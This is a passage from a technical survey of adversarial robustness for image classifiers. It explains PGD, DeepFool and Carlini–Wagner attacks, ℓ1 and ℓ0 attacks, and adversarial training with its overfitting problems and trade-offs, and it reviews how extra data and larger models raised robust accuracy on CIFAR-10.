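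Cycles also occur in real networks. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked twelve robust models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Successful attacks typically needed only two or three steps, while failed ones had often returned to a point they had already visited. The gradient there is the same as before, so PGD repeats the same steps and cannot succeed without a new start or a different step size. Doldo and colleagues stopped each run at the first repeated point, which gave exactly the same robust accuracy and cut the number of steps by about 90% or more on eight of the twelve models. Two models for CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, rarely produced cycles within 1,000 steps.

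Restarts mattered less than in the two-pixel example. When Doldo and colleagues jumped to a new random point after each cycle on seven CIFAR models, measured robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised PGD's success rate against image transformers but did not change which type of model was more vulnerable.

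### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and searches for the highest loss within it. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. One run of such an attack estimates robust accuracy at every budget. The estimate for a given budget is the share of images for which the smallest successful change found is larger than that budget. These estimates are upper bounds too, since a smaller successful change may exist.

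*DeepFool* (2015) does this by repeated linear approximation. For a linear classifier with two classes and score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the decision boundary is the flat surface where $f = 0$. The shortest ℓ2 route to it is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

For example, the linear classifier used above to explain FGSM has 3,072 weights of ±0.05 and a logit of 2.94. Its boundary is 1.06 away in ℓ2, which means changing every value by about 4.9/255. In a network, DeepFool uses the gradient of $f$ in place of $w$, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the boundary with each other class and steps towards the nearest one.

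Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower but finds smaller changes. It chooses a target class $t$ and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits of the altered image. The second term is the Carlini–Wagner loss, which measures how far the target class trails the strongest other class. With logits of 3, 2 and 0 and the second class as target, it equals 1. When κ = 0, it falls to zero as soon as the target class takes the lead, and from then on the search only tries to shrink the change. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives more confident mistakes that transfer better to other models.

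The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The attack leaves the label unchanged if $c$ is too small and changes the image more than necessary if $c$ is too large, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that works. To keep the image valid without clipping, they write each altered value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over $w_i$.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven losses. For the hardest target classes on MNIST, changes averaged 7.76 in ℓ2 norm with cross-entropy and 6.03 with the logit difference. Three losses built from softmax probabilities succeeded less than a quarter of the time on those targets. A confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes near the original image, so the attack needs a huge weight $c$ on the loss to get started. Closer to the boundary the probabilities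 respond strongly, and the same $c$ then makes the loss outweigh the penalty on the size of the change. Logits change much more evenly, so one value of $c$ suits the whole search.

Carlini and Wagner compared DeepFool with their own attack, which could use whichever target class was easiest. Their attack's average ℓ2 change was 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. Their ℓ∞ attack offered much less improvement. On CIFAR-10 its average change was 0.0092, slightly larger than the iterative sign attack's 0.0078, though it did better on the hardest targets.

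### Attacks with ℓ0 and ℓ1 budgets

Gradient descent can't minimise ℓ0 directly, because the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead run their ℓ2 attack, estimate which pixel contributed least to its success, and permanently restore that pixel to its original value. They repeat this with the remaining pixels until the attack fails. An earlier method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, starts with no changed pixels and adds pixels to the set it changes until the label changes. With random target classes on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 13 pixels on average, compared with at least 58 for the saliency map attack.

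Under ℓ1, the steepest step applies the whole budget to one value, but no value can move beyond the range from 0 to 1. An attacker must therefore change at least twelve values to use all of an ℓ1 budget of 12. Projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than λ to zero, with λ chosen so that the total fits the budget. For changes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a budget of 1, λ is 0.2 and the result is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Repeated projection therefore tends to leave a few large changes.

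If the attacker projects onto the ℓ1 ball and then clips to the valid range, the clipping leaves part of the budget unused. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) describes two ways to avoid this. The first is to project onto the intersection of the ball and the valid range. The second is the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the best permitted point under the current linear approximation and moves part of the way towards it. This needs no projection because the permitted set is convex, so each step stays inside it.

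Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the ℓ1 budget but also capped the change to each value, in 18 combinations of attack, dataset and normally trained model. Caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. High retention was guaranteed because they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95%, but the small size of the caps is informative. The attack has to apply the cap at every step. Clipping a finished perturbation instead lost up to 88 percentage points of success, because the attack could not use the freed budget on other values.

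### The shape of the loss surface

The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the image, so PGD could in principle stop at any of many local maxima, points from which no small permitted change raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues examined how much the outcome depends on the starting point. For each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained on PGD examples.

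The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, and were much lower on the networks trained to resist the attack. Yet the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The two-pixel example has a similar structure, with equal maxima at opposite corners of the square.

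Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. FGSM could not have found these, since it follows that gradient.

If 100,000 random starts produce no outlier, the starting points from which PGD would reach a much higher loss probably make up less than about 0.003% of the ball. Because the search used only PGD, it cannot rule out maxima that PGD doesn't reach from any starting point, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima could exist. The result also depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Gradient steps work poorly when the attacker can rotate the image instead of perturbing its pixels within the ball.

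### Is PGD close to the best gradient attack?

From these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss, will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every first-order attack.

Their own tests of other attacks supported this. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 left 45.8% accuracy, and 30 steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss with the same budget left 46.8%. On MNIST, with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3, PGD left 93.2% and the Carlini–Wagner loss left 94.0%.

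Using 20 random starts lowered accuracy on MNIST from 93.2% to 90.4%, and extending those runs to 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. Restarts can still help when the maxima they find have similar losses, because the model may classify an image near the decision boundary correctly at one maximum and wrongly at another.

On small networks, researchers can compare PGD with the exact answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is linear once we know which units are on, so a solver can search the on/off combinations and either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. The table gives results for four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for its own perturbation budget by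 a method that minimises a provable bound on the loss.

| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy by PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD overestimated robust accuracy only slightly at the smallest budget, but by almost ten percentage points at the largest. It was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball. This shows that PGD can fall well short of the worst case, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because the solver isn't a first-order attack. The networks were tiny by modern standards, with 4,804 ReLU units each.

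Shirian and colleagues' ℓ1 results are more direct evidence against a general version of the conjecture. Every perturbation that satisfies their cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could not do better with the cap. Yet on one ImageNet transformer, a cap of 4/255 raised the success rate of a refined ℓ1 version of PGD from 63.50% to 67.25%. The uncapped attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that a gradient attack could find.

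For larger networks, the best available comparison is AutoAttack, most of whose components use gradients. Doldo and colleagues' PGD runs came within one percentage point of RobustBench's AutoAttack-based figures on four of five ImageNet models, within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. The gap was almost twelve points for the CIFAR-10 network that Hou and Liu trained on attacked images. PGD is therefore often close to the strongest standard attacks, but not reliably enough to be the only attack in an evaluation. The conclusion that a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack fails in these cases, though the conjecture about maxima could still hold, because AutoAttack also uses losses other than cross-entropy.

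Ideally, we could tell from a PGD run whether the attack had come close to the worst case. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were trained on PGD examples, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because these two networks had similar average curves but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, respectively, at a budget of 0.2. But the curves came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar curves.

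The gradient directions are better evidence for Durgule's conclusion. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in one network and 0.20 in the other, although the two networks had similar accuracy at that budget. Durgule also infers that 20 steps were enough because the loss levelled off. But in the two-pixel example, the loss under PGD from the original image levels off after one step, at about a tenth of its true maximum.

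## Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples in 2014, but this one-step training left the networks vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues instead trained on examples generated with PGD, a multi-step attack. Their version of adversarial training is still the usual baseline for new defences.

### The min–max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in its norm ball:

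$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. If the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69) at every point in the ball, the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no permitted perturbation can cause a misclassification.

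Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between an approximate attack and a weight update:

1. Take a batch of training images and draw a random starting perturbation for each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for a set number of steps.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights.
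4. Change the weights to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, usually for many passes (epochs) through the training set.

The attack has to be rerun after each weight update because a perturbation that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. One random start per image is enough, since each image gets another in the next epoch.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

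Line 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result about functions defined as maxima, justifies this under certain conditions. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss in the ball around one image. If the loss has a continuous gradient in θ and only one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

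The defender can therefore find the worst perturbation and take an ordinary training step on the perturbed input, without working out how the perturbation would change with the weights.

Real networks do not meet these conditions. ReLU units have a kink at zero, so the gradient is not continuous, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. More seriously, PGD finds local maxima, which need not be the points of highest loss in the ball. The same researchers reply that the theorem still holds for a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, but this shows progress only against an attacker confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact.

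Several perturbations can also tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. The problem already appears in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both currently zero, if two perturbations produce the losses

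$$L_1 = 1 + 2a + b, \qquad L_2 = 1 - a + b$$

Both losses equal 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on $L_1$ lowers it to 0.5 but raises $L_2$ to 1.1. A step of the same size on $L_2$ lowers it to 0.8 but raises $L_1$ to 1.1. Either step raises the worst-case loss, and so would a smaller one. Lowering $b$ by 0.1 without changing $a$ would reduce both losses to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that Latorre and colleagues' method looks for such directions by mixing the gradients from several adversarial examples. Here, the mixture that gives this direction is one third of the first gradient and two thirds of the second.

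Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties can cause the same problem when steps are finite. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with similar losses in their own experiments. Even so, Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training beats their method on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations. They say current theory cannot explain this.

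Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if attacker and defender take turns making their best reply, they may never settle, even for a linear classifier that has a robust equilibrium. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to using a stand-in for the classification error. Minimising the cross-entropy is safe for the defender, but maximising it can lead the attacker to miss a misclassification. In a ten-class problem, a model that gives the correct class 20% and splits the rest evenly is right with a loss of 1.61. If it gives the correct class 45% and another class 50%, it is wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss would prefer the first outcome, even though the model is still right.

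The case for PGD training is therefore mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily, as we would expect if the theorem's conditions held.

### The 2017 models

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 40 steps of PGD and a CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of 2/255.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
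| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Strongest PGD transfer from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the MNIST architecture had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM, and the CIFAR-10 architecture had 3.5% under 20-step PGD.

The first layer of the MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Followed by a ReLU, such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, which removes moderate changes to dark pixels. This works well for MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which is not true of photographs. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image.

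Network size mattered a great deal. The smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and 64 hidden units. Ordinary training made it accurate, but training against PGD made it predict the same class for every image. A ten-class model that gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 whatever the perturbation, so a network that cannot keep its worst-case loss below 2.30 can lower it by ignoring the image.

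On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

Mądry and colleagues wrote that their methods specify "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". The min–max problem does specify such a guarantee, but their evidence came from attacks, which give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. They called their CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory". In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran an exact solver on a smaller MNIST network trained against PGD with a budget of 0.3. At a budget of 0.1, the network's exact robust accuracy was 96.7%, close to the 97.66% measured with PGD. At the training budget of 0.3, the problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time.

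### One-step training and label leaking

Seven-step PGD training computes seven gradients to attack each batch and another to update the weights, so it takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code took about 83 hours (4,966 minutes) on the hardware used by Wong and colleagues. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet, which used 53 machines with one GPU each. FGSM needs only one gradient for the attack, so researchers kept trying to make one-step training work.

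Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with batches of half clean and half attacked images. When they used FGSM, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8/255. They called this higher accuracy on attacked images label leaking. It occurs because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its perturbations are so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from them.

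They then switched to a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely, without using the correct label. Clean accuracy was now 77.6% and accuracy under that attack was 74.5%, so label leaking seemed to have stopped. But the iterative version of the same attack reduced accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking from an attack that did not use correct labels.

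Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Their wide network trained on FGSM examples was 90.3% accurate on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training by starting FGSM from a random point in the norm ball. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 against 50-step PGD with ten random starts. They used the same techniques to speed up training for all six networks.

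| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

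Wong and colleagues describe the one-step method as just as effective as PGD training, but in their table it is 4.6 percentage points behind. Most of the time saved came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic rather than the one-step method. With these changes, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and one-step training reached it in 6.3 minutes.

The two zeros are cases of what they named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that has been gaining robustness suddenly loses it within a couple of epochs. Its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, but stays high under FGSM. The collapse is easy to detect by running five steps of PGD on one training batch after each epoch, and training can be stopped when this accuracy drops.

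Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the perturbations. Starting from the original image, FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network can learn to resist those changes without learning to resist smaller ones. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a test in which PGD training used only perturbations of +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not seem to be essential.

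That paper's alternative explanation is that a random start shortens the final perturbation, which keeps it in a region where the linear approximation is better. This fits the table. After clipping, the perturbation is on average about 18% shorter in ℓ2 than FGSM's with a step of ε and 11% shorter with a step of 1.25ε, but no shorter with a step of 2ε, which caused a collapse. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists N-FGSM among the remedies, and N-FGSM makes perturbations longer by adding stronger noise and omitting the projection.

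A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), adding one delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that success depends on whether the network can recover. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts still produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Some other remedies reuse perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points. Another, GradAlign, penalises differences between the network's gradients at clean and perturbed images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* concludes that none of these methods adequately explains the collapse.

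### Robust overfitting

PGD training can gradually overfit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. Robust accuracy on test images rose to 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images fell throughout. Networks trained without adversarial examples rarely get noticeably worse on test images when training continues this long.

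| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Street-view house numbers, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Early stopping, which uses the network saved at its best point in training, avoids most of the damage. For the results in the table, that point was chosen using the test images, which inflates the accuracy slightly. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point for a smaller network, its robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set.

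"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" tested penalties on large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images. None of these did better on its own than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness still fell after peaking during training. Only extra images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement.

### Does robustness cost clean accuracy?

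Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the defender choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from the fact that robust error is the sum of clean error and the share of images that the model gets right until an attacker alters them. The training loss has a term for each:

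$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer throughout the ball, correct or not. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

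Rice and colleagues found that early stopping accounted for most of TRADES's large apparent advantage over PGD training. The robust accuracy of TRADES fell to 49.4% when they ran it to the end, while plain PGD training reached 57.7% when they stopped it early, using the same architecture and test attack as the TRADES experiment.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some data the trade-off is unavoidable. In their example, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label with probability $p$. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label.

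Suppose $p$ is 95%, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. Their average predicts the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean to the other side of zero, which reduces that accuracy to 0.1%. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy in this setting. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\gamma$, robust accuracy is at most $\gamma p/(1-p)$, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy here. When the weak features contradict the strong one in clean data, the weak features are almost always right, so an accurate classifier has to follow them. The attack makes the weak features contradict the strong one by pointing to the wrong label,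 and the classifier then gives that label.

Critics reply that photographs may not be like this. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), measured the distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. The closest pair was 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual budget, so some function could classify all these images correctly and robustly. They concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods. But a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would also be widely separated, because any two inputs with 10,000 noisy features differ greatly in at least one. Separation in a finite sample therefore doesn't rule out an unavoidable trade-off. Human vision is better evidence against one, since people recognise both clean and attacked images with little difficulty.

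The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the data and the attack. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy but gained almost no protection against iterative attacks. They noted that earlier work on smaller datasets had reported gains in clean accuracy, and suggested that adversarial training reduces ordinary overfitting when labelled images are scarce. However, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, showed that for a class of perceptible perturbations, adversarial training on too few examples can lower robust accuracy.

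### Theory and architecture since 2025

Recent theory identifies conditions under which a network can have both kinds of accuracy. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified image transformer, a network that uses attention to decide how much weight to give each patch of an image. In their data, one patch contains a class signal of length $\|\mu\|$ and the others contain only noise. The attacker can move each patch by at most τ. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and τ is below a limit proportional to $\|\mu\|$, adversarial training fits the training set almost perfectly, and the test errors satisfy

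$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-K}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-K(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2}$$

where $K$ grows with the dimension and the strength of the signal. If τ is half of $\|\mu\|$, the exponent in the robust bound is only a quarter as large, but both errors still approach zero as $K$ grows. The result does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose attacker can reverse the features that the most accurate classifier needs. Here the attacker cannot erase the signal. A moderately large τ does have another effect, which is to keep the attention weights almost uniform, so that the transformer behaves like a linear model.

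More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied the gap between robust error on training and test data. They considered models that predict a number and whose output changes by at most $M$ per unit of ℓ2 distance. If σ² is the part of the squared error that no model can avoid, $\hat R$ the clean training error and ρ the budget, then

$$\text{gap} \ge \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + M\rho\big)^2$$

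For instance, if σ² is 0.25, the model fits the training data perfectly and $M\rho$ is 0.2, the gap is at least 0.21. A model that memorises noisy labels must therefore do worse on new data. But the bound is largest when there is no attacker (ρ is zero), so it doesn't explain why long training damages robust accuracy so much more than clean accuracy.

Other methods directly increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two of them. The simpler one estimates the distance with the same linear approximation as DeepFool and penalises the network when the estimate falls below a target. This avoids running an attack for every batch, but the estimate can be wrong where the network's function curves. The other, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, uses an iterative attack to find the nearest boundary point. It prioritises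 the images closest to the boundary, because moving the boundary away from one image can bring it nearer to another.

The activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies, also affects robust accuracy. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply this function bends and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. One family of functions they tested was $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, which is the common Swish function when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative is α/2. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, so the best functions bent more sharply than standard Swish but less abruptly than ReLU. The same range was best for two architectures, three training methods and both CIFAR datasets. Yu and colleagues trained only one network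 per setting, so the repeated pattern is better evidence than the exact position of any one peak.

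## How data and model size raised robust accuracy

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. By 2024 the record was 73.71% under AutoAttack, a harder test. The training method had changed little. Most of the gain came from more training images, and much of the rest came from larger networks.

The table lists the main steps on Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of convolutional networks named by depth and width. WRN-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design.

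| Year | What changed | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TRADES loss, no extra images | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | larger network, no extra images | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | larger network, extra photographs | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | generated images | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
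| 2023 | better generated images | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | modified architecture | RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | more images, larger network | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Four of these rows use the same architecture, which makes the effect of the data easier to see. Extra photographs added 8.7 percentage points, generated images did about as well as photographs, and better generated images added another 4.6 points. Peng and colleagues' architectural changes in 2023 added only 0.4. The training recipes also differed, so these are not controlled experiments. But RobustBench lists a much smaller 18-layer network that reached 58.50% with generated images, more than WRN-70-16 reached without extra images.

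### Why robust training needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple Gaussian model to explain why robustness requires more data. In this model, an image has $d$ values, and value $i$ has mean $\theta_i$ in one class and $-\theta_i$ in the other. Each $\theta_i$ is +1 or −1, but the learner doesn't know which. Each value also has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner flips the signs of the images from the second class, averages all $n$ training images to get weights $w$, and classifies a new image $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$.

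With 3,072 values and σ = 5, a classifier trained on a single image is right about 98% of the time. Each weight is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel over thousands of values. An attacker who can change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the correct class's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The errors do not cancel in this sum, because noise in a weight makes its absolute value larger on average. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, robust accuracy is about 1%. Ten training images raise it to about 93%, and twenty raise it above 99%.

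When noise dominates the weights, the average score after the attack is roughly

$$d\left(1 - \varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\right)$$

This is positive only if $n$ exceeds $2\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/\pi$, which is about 4 in the example. One image is enough for good clean accuracy as long as σ grows no faster than $d^{1/4}$. When σ grows at that rate, the number of images needed for robustness grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

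Schmidt and colleagues proved, for a Gaussian model of the data, that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning whatever the training algorithm or model family. They also found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets. The size of the gap depends on the data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that the number of images need not grow with dimension if a flat boundary separates the classes by a wide enough margin. We therefore can't use the Gaussian model to work out how many photographs a deep network needs, but it does fit the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

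### Images without labels

The extra images don't need human labels. In the Gaussian example, the learner can use the 98% accurate classifier learned from one labelled image to label thousands of others, then average them all. The few wrong labels shrink the average slightly but barely change its direction. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved that in this Gaussian model, robust accuracy needs no more labels than clean accuracy.

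They used the same procedure on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. This raised robust accuracy more than five points above the previous best. On street-view house numbers, adding extra images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain from adding them with labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), similarly found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

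### Generated images

Gowal and colleagues' *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model, which made more realistic images, and set a record for robust accuracy without any external dataset.

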